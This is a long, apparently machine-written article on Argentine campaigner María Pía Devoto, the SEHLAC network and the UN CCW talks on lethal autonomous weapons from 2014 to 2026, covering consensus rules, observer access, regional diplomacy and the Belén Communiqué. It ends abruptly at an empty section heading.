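# María Pía Devoto and SEHLAC at the Geneva expert meetings on autonomous weapons

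## The Geneva talks, SEHLAC and María Pía Devoto

María Pía Devoto is an Argentine disarmament campaigner. She directs the Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP, Association for Public Policies), a non-governmental organisation, and has coordinated SEHLAC, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean. SEHLAC belongs to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets from sensor data without a further human decision. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and SEHLAC has spoken there as an observer. An observer's influence depends on the rules of the talks, under which only states make decisions and any state can block one.

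### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols that states join separately. For example, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby traps. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite a 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers, because states agreed on it before armies had deployed them.

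Autonomous weapons reached the agenda in 2013, when the member states asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, a term diplomats still use. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and their reports went to the meetings of the member states. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the member states replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. A UN record from 2017 lists Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as its chair. The group is open to all member states, states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. It first met in November 2017 and has met every year since.

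The group makes recommendations to the member states, which make the decisions. In 2018, for instance, the group agreed on a set of guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them. It added one more principle in 2019, and the member states' annual meeting endorsed the list that year. The member states also set the group's task. The UN's *Informe final* (2023) reproduces the 2022 annual meeting's decision on the group's work, and the 2023 meeting gave the group a mandate for 2024 and 2025 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This mandate let the experts draft language fit for a treaty, which they did in the chair's "rolling text", but left the choice between a treaty and a political declaration to the member states, who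 had a review conference due in 2026.

Both bodies work by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. The 2024–2025 mandate required the experts to formulate their elements by consensus, and a meeting of member states then had to approve any result the same way, giving opponents two chances to stop a text.

A single state's objection can keep a subject off the convention's agenda. At the 2021 review conference, Russia blocked an agenda item on Protocol III, which covers incendiary weapons, and members have since had no dedicated place to discuss how states apply it. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a later attempt to reopen the matter, in which nine states, including Costa Rica and Mexico, asked for informal consultations and a specific item on the next year's agenda. The European Union, Japan, Latvia and the United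 Kingdom supported the request, but Russia said it saw no justification for separate discussions on the protocol. A majority has no formal effect in the CCW, but it can carry a proposal in forums where states vote. Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* reported that 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2026.

A serious argument for the Geneva forum is that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons attend it, and a treaty they helped write would presumably cover more of the relevant arsenals than one written without them. Argentina and Brazil, two of the region's largest delegations, differ in how much weight they give the forum. At the November 2024 annual meeting, Argentina, China, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate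 place for the subject. Brazil agreed that having all major stakeholders present was an advantage, but said that it was not an absolute value and, in the words Varella quoted, "should not be an excuse to defeat the purpose" of regulation through indefinite delay.

### What observers may do

Non-governmental organisations attend the meetings alongside the delegations as observers. They can submit papers and ask to speak, but they take no part in decisions, so their objections do not block consensus.

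The UN's speaker logs give an idea of the routine. *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019) lists the order and length of every speech on 27 March 2019, when the expert group met from 10:12 until almost 13:00. Thirteen states and the European Union spoke before the chair turned to a block of seven campaign and research organisations at 11:49. SEHLAC spoke fifth in the block, nearly two hours into the session, for 2 minutes 37 seconds. After the block, South Africa, Chile and eight other states spoke next.

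The speaking order was flexible that morning, and a research institute from Hiroshima spoke earlier, between Estonia and Germany. One observer, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition was then known, spoke for seven minutes, about as long as the United Kingdom, while Poland and Iraq each took less than a minute and a half. At another session that the UN logged, eight observers spoke in a row, each for at least two and a half minutes and none for much more than three, which suggests a time limit. SEHLAC spoke for 2 minutes 39 seconds, long enough to read about one page of text. A page can hold a position and a request or two, but hardly a reply to what delegations have said.

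Non-governmental organisations' participation depends on the member states' goodwill. In November 2024 the states held their annual meeting in Geneva, which receives the expert group's work and sets its calendar. The first item was confirming the rules of procedure, normally a formality. Chapter 10 of those rules deals with observers, and Russia agreed to confirm them only on certain conditions. Non-governmental organisations could attend official plenary meetings and submit documents, but each could make only one statement, informally, in a special segment after states had finished with every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that Chapter 10 was vague and that observers had made political statements in the past.

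Varella's report names eleven of the delegations that rejected the proposal, and Peru is the only Latin American one among them. Austria argued that delegations can already raise a point of order against a political speech, and that the text of the rules makes clear that observers are meant to take an active part. It also recalled that non-governmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been instrumental in creating the convention. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily, which would come close to amending them, and Peru agreed.

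None of this changed Russia's position, and after hours of closed consultations the chair announced that states could not confirm the rules. The meeting continued in "informal mode", without the UN's public webcast. The dispute had taken up most of the first day, as it had the year before over the same item. On the last day, states argued about how the final report should describe the move to informal mode. Russia wanted it to say that the members had decided on the change, while most speakers insisted that the chair had proposed a practical arrangement because there was no consensus. The adopted wording followed the majority's version and added that the arrangement set no precedent.

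Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which itself speaks at these meetings as an observer. She is therefore an interested party when she says that Russia "took the conference hostage", but the paragraph she reproduces from the final report supports her account of the sequence of events. Russia did not stop observers from speaking. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a British organisation, all addressed autonomous weapons during the informal debate. Human Rights Watch complained, among other things, that the expert group's consultations between sessions that year had separated observers from member states. Ireland and Mexico asked for those consultations to be fully inclusive. Russia's actions still led to the loss of a day and the webcast, and showed that one state can reopen the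 question of access whenever the rules come up for confirmation.

### A network with several voices

SEHLAC dates from 2008. UIA's *Seguridad Humana en América Latina y el Caribe (SEHLAC)*, an entry in a directory of international organisations, describes its aim as reducing armed violence in the region through awareness-raising, lobbying and work on public policy. Autonomous weapons are one of several subjects it works on. The network is also a member of a coalition on explosive weapons and a partner of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

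SEHLAC's members are national organisations and individual experts. *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020), its publication on the risks of autonomous weapons, credits APP for Argentina, the Instituto de Ecología Política for Chile, the Campaña Colombiana contra Minas (the Colombian campaign against landmines) for Colombia and the children's rights organisation ECPAT for Guatemala. It credits individuals for El Salvador, Mexico and Peru. Wanda Muñoz of SEHLAC Mexico was the contact for the publication.

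Several of these people could speak for the network in Geneva. Camilo Serna, deputy director of the Colombian campaign, is a founding member of SEHLAC. The Monitor's *Camilo Serna* credits him with work in civil society's negotiating teams on cluster munitions in 2008, on a proposed sixth CCW protocol in 2011 and in the UN discussions on autonomous weapons. When a UN log lists a speaker only as "SEHLAC", that person may have been Devoto, Serna, Muñoz or someone else, so the speech can be attributed only to the network.

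SEHLAC has more influence in the Stop Killer Robots coalition than its size would suggest. A steering committee of twelve leads the coalition's more than 300 member organisations. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* describes the committee as five international organisations, six national ones and one regional network, which is SEHLAC.

### Devoto's roles and views

Devoto studied political science, international relations and economics, and says she has been involved in disarmament "since…forever". In *Maria Pia*, a short Stop Killer Robots interview from the early 2020s, she explains that she works in Argentina with local organisations, regionally through SEHLAC, and globally through humanitarian disarmament networks. She had heard of killer robots early on, but says she "didn't understand the issue and the implications" until she became more involved in the campaign.

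Her most visible work for the coalition came on 26–28 February 2020, when APP hosted the coalition's second global meeting in Buenos Aires for more than 80 campaigners from 35 countries. Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* names her as SEHLAC's coordinator and leader of the local team, and lists her on the opening press conference panel with the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams. The panel appealed to Argentina's new government and other Latin American countries to help launch negotiations on a ban treaty. That week, a small delegation of campaigners met Argentina's defence minister and vice minister of foreign affairs. Diplomats from Argentina and Paraguay joined a session on the limits of the CCW talks in Geneva and ways to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

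Devoto gave her reasons that week to the Argentine news agency Télam, whose interview appears in Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020). She called it completely unacceptable to delegate the decision to kill to a machine, and asked for a preventive ban modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. She answered the argument that robot soldiers feel no hunger, tiredness or pain by saying that they also have no room for compassion and cannot analyse a complex, changing situation in context.

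The argument about context depends on what machines can do, so better machines could weaken it. Devoto's objection to delegating the decision at all would apply even to a machine that never picked a wrong target. She relies on this second argument in the later interview for Stop Killer Robots, where she says that growing autonomy in weapons "completely changes warfare, transforming it in a total dehumanization".

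Devoto told Télam that campaigners are not against some autonomy in weapons, provided that humans keep meaningful control over the critical functions, which in these debates means selecting and attacking targets. The campaign's examples followed the same distinction. It counted a South Korean sentry robot that could identify, track and fire on intruders as a precursor of killer robots, but left out the American drone that had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani the month before, because a human had operated it remotely.

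Devoto is fairly moderate about technology in general. She thinks it brings many benefits, "but there is always a 'but'", and she names the loss of privacy and jobs. As part of the remedy, she thinks each country should write its own ethical principles and carry out a plan, in addition to whatever international bodies do.

It is only partly clear which of her posts Devoto still holds. She was director of APP in August 2026, according to the notice for *Closing the ammunition gap*, an Arms Trade Treaty side event where she was due to present a paper on ammunition management in MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc. *We urge Paraguay and UN member states to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), by the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, contains the latest dated mention of her as SEHLAC's coordinator. It describes a meeting with state institutions on 10 April 2024 that she joined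 by video. SEHLAC still has its seat on the steering committee, but by October 2026 Stop Killer Robots listed the Colombian landmine campaign as the network's representative there. Devoto may still be coordinator, since a different person can represent the network on the committee, but there is not enough evidence to describe her as holding either role now.

### The ammunition statement of May 2022

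SEHLAC's *Declaración al Grupo de Trabajo de composición abierta sobre municiones convencionales* (2022) is dated 25 May 2022 and addressed to a UN working group on conventional ammunition, which was then holding its first substantive session. After the greetings, it begins "Soy Maria Pia Devoto y en nombre de SEHLAC" ("I am María Pía Devoto, and on behalf of SEHLAC"). A line under the title appears to be a clumsy translation of "check against delivery", the usual warning that a speaker may depart from the script.

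She began with the region's problems: high rates of armed violence, organised crime, badly managed ammunition depots and trafficking from them. She argued that the steady supply of ammunition to everyone who might use it, including state forces acting unlawfully, helps to explain the violence. Most countries in the region regulate private purchases and sales, and in Colombia, Mexico, Honduras and Venezuela only the government may trade in ammunition. But controls differ widely between states, and rules on storage and disposal have gaps.

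Five requests to states followed:

- find the weak points in their own control systems;
- exchange information and coordinate with other states against trafficking;
- control transfers and re-transfers under national procedures;
- cooperate more to secure stockpiles;
- invest in the capacity to manage them.

She closed by saying she hoped states would make strong political commitments on a new framework, address technical matters, and treat implementation as a duty. The General Assembly adopted a global framework on ammunition management in December 2023.

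Devoto's speech is practical and regional, and in it she asks for steps that a ministry could start on without waiting for a treaty. It is evidence of how she addresses delegations, but not of what she said about autonomous weapons.

Even her own organisations' texts rarely identify the speaker so clearly. The Association for Public Policies (APP) addressed the Arms Trade Treaty's conference in Geneva, which the treaty's *Informe de la Presidencia a la CEP12* (2026) dates to 24–28 August 2026. The written statement carried no personal name, although APP's director was on the programme of a side event. It returned to information exchange between states, one of Devoto's requests of 2022, but it can be attributed only to APP. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) identifies SEHLAC's speaker at the UN's consultations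 in New York in May 2025 only as "Ms."

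## The ban campaign and the stalled talks, 2014 to 2022

Latin American governments provided much of the early support for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) lists every state that had called for a ban, with the date of each call. Ecuador and Cuba called for one at the first informal meeting in May 2014. Bolivia followed in April 2015, and Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile and Nicaragua within a single week in April 2016. Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela and Guatemala joined on 12 and 13 December 2016, during the review conference that set up the expert group. By the end of 2016, 12 of the 19 states that had called for a ban were Latin American. Brazil joined in 2017, and Colombia and El Salvador in 2018.

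The totals vary slightly between sources. In an April note for ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation that sent observers to the talks, Regina Surber counted 28 states but named only 27, 14 of them Latin American. She left out Peru, so the better figure is 15 Latin American states out of 28.

### The argument about definitions

Opponents of a treaty could answer these calls by saying that nobody had agreed what it would prohibit. Campaigners in the region responded to this argument in *Robots asesinos* (2017), a Spanish-language bulletin of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It has no named author but lists the web addresses of the coalition, SEHLAC and the Colombian landmine campaign.

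The writers conceded that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, which made it hard to point to one that states should ban. But blinding lasers were also unfinished when states banned them, and a short definition had been enough. The writers attributed the difference to money, since governments had surely spent less on blinding lasers than on autonomy. They also disliked the questions set for the expert group's first session, such as whether autonomous systems are better thought of as physical robots or virtual machines. In their view, such debates favoured people who already knew what was under development.

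Their own definition covers any device built as a weapon that can select a target by itself and destroy or harm it. If a human defines the target or decides whether to cause the damage, the weapon is not autonomous, even if it flies and avoids obstacles unaided. A self-driving car is not an autonomous weapon either, because it hurts people only when it fails. The definition is workable, but it leaves open how much the human has to do, since an operator who takes two seconds to approve a machine's choice of target has technically intervened.

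The writers complained that five years had passed without a definition or a legal case for a ban, and asked how many more would pass before the weapons became real. They counted from November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard published an early report calling for a ban. A lack of funds caused some of the delay, pushing the expert group's first session from August to November 2017. The bulletin was campaign literature, not a statement to the expert group, and it does not mention Devoto.

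### The 2018 proposal for a negotiating mandate

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW stop discussing options and start negotiating. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) includes notes on how Brazil presented the idea to the UN General Assembly that October. On 10 October, Brazil described it as a mandate for a legally binding "positive obligation" to keep humans in control. On 29 October, it spoke of an obligation to outlaw any weapon system without such control. The two obligations would have similar effects, but the first has a tactical advantage because negotiators can set out what the human must do without first agreeing on what autonomy is.

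Civil society backed a mandate. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the expert group in August that it supported starting negotiations in 2019 on a binding instrument, and repeated Brazil's remark that the world was watching.

Other governments in the region also wanted a binding instrument. Cuba asked for a protocol prohibiting the weapons as soon as possible, before large-scale production began. El Salvador wanted an instrument that would let states control the weapons, and regretted that the CCW had reached no substantial agreement that year. Cuba and Argentina considered the CCW the right place to negotiate.

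France and Germany offered a weaker alternative, a political declaration on human control, which German officials described as a first step. Finland said states should not ban these weapons before agreeing on their characteristics, and Russia called the subject "extremely premature and speculative". Under the consensus rule, such objections were enough to stop the proposal. In November 2018 the annual meeting gave the expert group seven more days of meetings in 2019.

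### SEHLAC's statement of 27 March 2019

Campaigners met in Berlin on 22 and 23 March 2019, just before the next session in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) lists Devoto as SEHLAC's participant and as the speaker on Latin America in a panel on regional work.

SEHLAC addressed the expert group on 27 March 2019, during the debate on policy options. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists the speaker as "SEHLAC Network (Mr.)", which rules out Devoto. It was the network's only listed speech at that year's two sessions. In the United Nations (2019) list of participants, Camilo Serna is the only delegate under SEHLAC's name, and Devoto appears under the Association for Public Policies. So Serna was probably the speaker, but neither source confirms it.

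The lack of information about the speech's content is a more serious gap. The speakers' list and the UN log of the recording show when SEHLAC spoke and for how long, but not what it asked for, what it thought of the pace of the talks, or whether it praised or criticised any states.

The wider coalition's position that morning is much clearer. Mary Wareham, its coordinator, had spoken about twenty minutes earlier, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019) reproduces her text. She asked for a treaty against weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, covering development and production as well as use. She gave nine reasons, several of them practical. She said a simple ban would be easier to enforce than complex regulations. It would also help close an accountability gap, because under existing law it would usually be impossible to hold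 anyone responsible for unlawful harm by such a weapon. She added that states could not rely on their own legal reviews of new weapons, since only about 30 states conducted them, to varying standards, and none released the results.

Wareham rejected political declarations and codes of conduct as substitutes. She said it was "time to look elsewhere" if the CCW could not produce a negotiating mandate in 2019. As a member of the coalition, SEHLAC presumably agreed with the main demand, but it may have argued its own case quite differently.

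### The case for and against new law

The chair had asked delegations to compare four approaches. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) lists them as a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, guidelines or codes of conduct, and better implementation of existing law. Of the 36 individual states that Reaching Critical Will lists in the debate, ten were Latin American and only two were African. Surber suggested that African delegations, which are often small, were largely absent because a UN expert group on outer space was meeting at the same time.

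Much of the disagreement was about whether existing law was enough. Acheson (2019), in *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up*, reported the United Kingdom's view that a new legal instrument "would not have any practical effect" and that states should keep applying existing law. According to ICT4Peace, the United States and the United Kingdom often said there was no empirical evidence of gaps in the law. They and Russia also argued that autonomous weapons might sometimes perform better than humans and so comply better with the law of armed conflict.

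Brazil replied that a new instrument would have no negative effects on states that already followed international law. This addressed concerns about harm but not the British objection, since a treaty that only restated existing duties would be harmless but useless. Peru gave a better reply, asking how much suffering diplomats could have prevented by dealing with landmines and cluster bombs sooner. General rules on warfare already applied to those weapons, but many states still concluded that they needed specific bans. In the afternoon, according to Digital Watch, another delegation argued that the cluster munitions treaty had influenced even countries that never ratified it.

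A delegation that Digital Watch does not name defended national weapon reviews with the example of a radar that can direct artillery fire at enemy mortar positions. Tests had shown that it located targets well but had trouble telling mortars from shells and sometimes gave warnings when there was no threat. The reviewers' discovery of these faults supports the case for reviews, but the example is less reassuring about weapons that would fire on such warnings without human approval.

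The opponents had other reasons too. The United States worried about the "stigmatisation of technology" and said it could not accept negotiations on a prohibition. Russia opposed both legal and political measures, and argued that a ban based on the moral foundations of humanitarian law would artificially divide weapons into good and bad. The Netherlands warned that rushing into an agreement could weaken existing protections. Acheson, who works for Reaching Critical Will and favours a ban, quotes these positions mostly in short excerpts within hostile commentary, so the delegations' full reasoning may have been stronger than it appears there.

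Finland stressed the participation of "militarily significant states", quoting the convention's preamble. Acheson took this as a claim that powerful countries should have more say, and compared it with the way nuclear-armed states had dismissed supporters of a nuclear ban.

But Surber's note also gave practical grounds for Finland's point. If supporters of a ban took the subject to another forum, the states leading development would probably not follow, and a ban might lead them to continue their work in secret. A ban would be difficult to verify in any case, because autonomy cannot be seen from outside and an operator could change the software after an attack. Wareham answered that stigma would influence even states that stayed out of a treaty. The example of cluster munitions gives that some support, though cluster bombs are much easier to recognise than software.

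In Surber's view, the week's only concrete progress was that the "Possible Guiding Principles" of 2018 became the "Guiding Principles". She attributed the slow pace to the consensus rule and a lack of urgency among the militarily significant states.

### "Human control" and the 2019 report

When the expert group returned in August to finish its report, the main fight was over the phrase "human control". Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW*, described a final meeting that lasted until 03:08. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the phrase but accepted a reference to "consideration of the human element". Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to restore it. In the early hours, the American delegation said it would be open to discussing human control in future. Brazil, Chile and others took this to mean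 that the subject would be central the next year.

Acheson blamed both the consensus rule and the meeting's unequal treatment of states. Russia asked for changes in every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations, and its edits went up on a screen for everyone to work through. Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why language on algorithmic bias had disappeared. Majority voting would not necessarily end this unequal treatment.

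The annual meeting in November 2019 gave the group ten days of meetings in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021. The group was to produce consensus recommendations on a "normative and operational framework", which could mean a treaty or something much weaker. Brazil, Chile, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Venezuela repeated their support for a ban, according to Wareham and Kantack, while Russia and the United States still opposed both binding and political measures. Serna was SEHLAC's delegate. The coalition kept working in Geneva after its deadline for a negotiating mandate had passed, and it presented a paper at the meeting on the elements of a treaty.

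### Devoto's appeal in Buenos Aires

Devoto made her best-documented remarks of this period at the coalition's meeting in Buenos Aires in February 2020, rather than at the Geneva talks. In a Télam interview published by Notife, she called on "our countries" to lead international negotiations for a ban. Argentina had supported a ban since 2016, so she was asking her own government to go further and lead negotiations for one. She did not discuss the pace of the expert group or criticise any delegation in the published interview.

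SEHLAC's *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020) supports the same appeal with regional history. Latin America was the first region to declare itself free of nuclear weapons, through the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, and in 2010 Central America became the first region free of antipersonnel mines. The publication also appeals to the region's self-interest, arguing that weapons developed elsewhere could affect it severely even though it uses artificial intelligence mainly in fields such as industry, finance and health. The precedents are only partly helpful, because Latin American states could agree among themselves to keep nuclear weapons off their territory, while a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons depends on the countries that want to build them.

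### Two groups in 2021

Latin American delegations increasingly spoke together in 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists Brazil, Chile and Mexico separately on the opening day in August. The next day they joined Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand in a statement on the human role in the use of force. By late September the three were speaking as their own group.

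A second, cross-regional group began in August with Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Peru, Uruguay, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Argentina joined within days and Ecuador by September, making seven of its ten members Latin American. In December it had eleven members, presumably including Nigeria, which delivered one of its statements. Nine delegations shared the work of speaking for the group that month. Cuba and Venezuela stayed outside both groups.

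The speakers' lists do not show how the two groups' proposals differed. The countries' earlier positions do not explain the division either, because every Latin American country in the two groups except Uruguay had called for a ban by the end of 2018. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Brazil called a binding instrument "the best option to ensure human control" in a UN debate before the 2021 review conference and warned that the chance to adopt one was shrinking quickly.

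SEHLAC is not listed among the speakers at the September and December sessions. In December the coalition spoke on all five days, and the World Council of Churches was the only other non-governmental organisation listed. The final round of speeches, on 8 December, was headed "On procedural report", and Brazil spoke last, for itself, Chile and Mexico. A procedural report records how a group conducted its work, so the heading suggests that the experts finished without the substantive recommendations that the member states had requested two years earlier.

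## From the Belén Communiqué to the 2026 review conference

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held a conference in San José on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. It was the first meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments on the subject. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch report in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that officials came from nearly every country in the region. Thirteen observer states also attended, including Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both asked for a binding treaty.

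### What the communiqué commits states to

The conference ended with the Belén Communiqué. According to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, 29 states of the region, including Argentina, took part and 33 issued the call, so at least four endorsed it without attending.

These states promised to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations. They called meaningful human control "paramount" for preventing further dehumanisation of warfare and for keeping people and states responsible for their actions in war. They based this on human rights law, the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. They also invoked the Martens Clause, which applies principles of humanity and public conscience in cases treaties do not cover.

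The promise is political and fairly loose. Moyes (2023), in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, pointed out that it sets a common goal but no specific roadmap. He thought its main value was that it normalized work outside the CCW and brought in Caribbean states that do not belong to the convention.

A week earlier, on 16 February, the United States had proposed a declaration of non-binding best practices for military AI, and the Netherlands had published a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed. Docherty and Wareham considered the communiqué much stronger than either. None of the three texts is binding, but only the Latin American and Caribbean states asked for new law.

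The communiqué leaves the choice of forum open by referring to "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Docherty and Wareham wanted to move negotiations out of the CCW, either to the General Assembly or to an independent process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. By their account, like-minded states have concluded strong treaties this way in 15 months or less, though the speed comes partly from the absence of opponents.

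### Whether campaigners moved these governments

Stop Killer Robots held a global meeting in San José from 20 to 22 February, just before the government conference. Jacqulyn Kantack, a law student who had worked for Human Rights Watch, attended and wrote an account of the week. Costa Rica's vice minister of multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, discussed the political obstacles with campaigners at the closing session. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted him as saying "We cannot wait any longer." Costa Rica then let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the conference.

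SEHLAC probably had people in San José, since it was the coalition's network for the region. But Kantack does not mention the network or Devoto, and neither do Docherty and Wareham. The part SEHLAC and Devoto played in the conference, if any, is unknown.

Kantack credits the coalition with much of the progress, including the support of 86 states for a binding instrument. The dates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because no government organises a conference for more than forty delegations in three days. The campaign more likely planned its meeting around Costa Rica's. FUNPADEM's role is stronger evidence, because a co-organiser can influence the agenda, the speakers and perhaps the draft text. But it is unclear how FUNPADEM and the government divided the work, and a local organisation that helps to run a conference does not necessarily belong to the campaign.

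The communiqué's wording also resembles the campaign's position in combining prohibitions with regulations. Kantack explains that the campaign first concentrated on banning weapons without meaningful human control, and later added a ban on systems that target people and regulations for the rest. However, the ICRC, whose president spoke at the conference, also supports this combination, so the states could have taken the idea from either organization or from each other.

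The main reason for doubt is that fifteen Latin American states, including Costa Rica, had called for a ban by the end of 2018. Campaigners may have helped persuade them before then, but the events of February 2023 cannot explain a view they already held.

That leaves at least 18 of the 33 endorsers, many of them Caribbean, and the case for influence is better here. Later in 2023 Caribbean governments adopted their own declaration at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* describes the coalition as a partner of the regional security agency for the event. The declaration stresses the risk that criminals and terrorist groups could obtain the weapons, which governments in the region would have worried about without campaigners. Other institutions also pressed these governments. The ICRC's director for the Americas urged Caribbean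 states to agree on a strong declaration, and listed regional texts that had followed Belén that year: a resolution of the Organization of American States (OAS), a communiqué of the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament.

Devoto's one well-documented contact with a government in these years was with Paraguay, which was also not among the fifteen. In early 2024 the UN asked states and civil society for their views on autonomous weapons, for a report by the Secretary-General. TEDIC invited Paraguay's defence council, its defence and foreign ministries and two congressional commissions to a joint working group on the request. Devoto briefed the group by video in April on the ethical and social problems, and emphasised Paraguay's role in the global debate. Later that month the head of the defence council, Admiral Cíbar Benítez, attended Austria's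 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. Around the same time, a Paraguayan deputy signed the campaign's pledge to support a treaty.

TEDIC credits Devoto with laying the groundwork for the debate, but as the host it had reason to be generous. The sequence is good evidence of access, and perhaps of attention, but it does not establish that Paraguay changed its policy. TEDIC's *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization* also states the campaigners' aims clearly and says little about effects. It describes an exhibition they showed at an OAS assembly "to pressure Latin American governments".

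Internal ministry records would provide better evidence. Successive drafts of the communiqué, with the origin of each change, would show whether campaigners supplied any of the language. Delegations' instructions from before and after a briefing would show whether the briefing changed them. Without those records, a comparison of states that had no position in 2018 could show whether those the campaign worked with moved earlier or further than the others. On present evidence, campaigners probably did more to bring in new governments and keep the subject on the agenda than to change the positions of Brazil, Mexico or Costa Rica.

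### SEHLAC in Geneva and New York

SEHLAC addressed the expert group again on the afternoon of 26 August 2024. The United Nations' *2024 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2024) lists the speech at 15:36. It was the last of eight observer speeches before Germany opened the states' part of the debate. The list does not include the speaker's name or the text of the speech, so it does not show what SEHLAC demanded or how it judged the group's progress.

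Eight Latin American delegations spoke later that afternoon: Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru, Brazil, Guatemala, Cuba, Panama and Venezuela. Together they spoke for about 23 minutes, almost exactly as long as the eight observers, while Russia alone spoke for nearly 27 minutes.

SEHLAC also spoke at consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which were separate from the Geneva talks. The General Assembly had called them to discuss the Secretary-General's report and had opened them to all UN members and civil society. Reaching Critical Will lists three speeches by the network: one by a woman after the introduction of the report, one by a man on security and one by a woman on ethics. Devoto therefore did not give the security speech, but she or a colleague could have given either of the others. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) posted statements from Amnesty International, Human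 Rights Watch and several other organisations but none from SEHLAC, so only the topics of its speeches can be reported here.

It is unclear whether SEHLAC or Devoto spoke in Geneva in 2025 and 2026. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session that opened on 2 March 2026, records Russia's condition for confirming the rules of procedure. Non-governmental organisations could speak and submit papers only within their competence, "in a non-politicized manner without making any accusations against States Parties". If anyone ignored this, Russia would treat the confirmation as void. Russia described the condition as the compromise of the 2024 and 2025 sessions, and it resembles the one Russia set at the November 2024 annual meeting.

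The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took note and promised to uphold the rights of delegations, and nobody objected. A campaigner who told the meeting which states were delaying a treaty now risked giving one of them a reason to stop the session.

### The rolling text and the 42 states

Meanwhile the experts worked on the chair's rolling text, which is arranged in boxes. The first box characterises the weapons. After the September 2025 session the chair replaced "user" with "operator" there, and restored "identify" beside "select and engage" because some delegations regarded identifying a target and selecting it as separate steps. If a weapon has to perform all three functions to count, one that selects and attacks targets from among those a human has already identified might fall outside the text.

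The draft's central safeguard, as quoted by ThePrint, was "context appropriate human judgment and control", meant to ensure that such systems comply with the law of armed conflict. Delegations reviewed the text box by box, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. This protected states from being held to a concession if the full text was not agreed, but it also left every paragraph open until the last night.

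In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement declaring the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, saying they were ready to begin and asking others to join them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2025) lists the statement under 5 September. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's view that states at that year's sessions shared much common ground, including on combining prohibitions with regulations, and that a small group was abusing the consensus rule to weaken the language.

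Brazil gave the statement a more formal status by submitting it as a working paper at the annual meeting on 12 November. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined that day, bringing the total to 46. In Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), Elizabeth Minor noted that the group included both states with a military interest in the weapons and those the weapons could harm most.

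The meeting gave them little chance to build on this. States had struggled to find a chair, and Uganda's representative agreed to do it on condition that the meeting would be short. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### Argentina and the regional line

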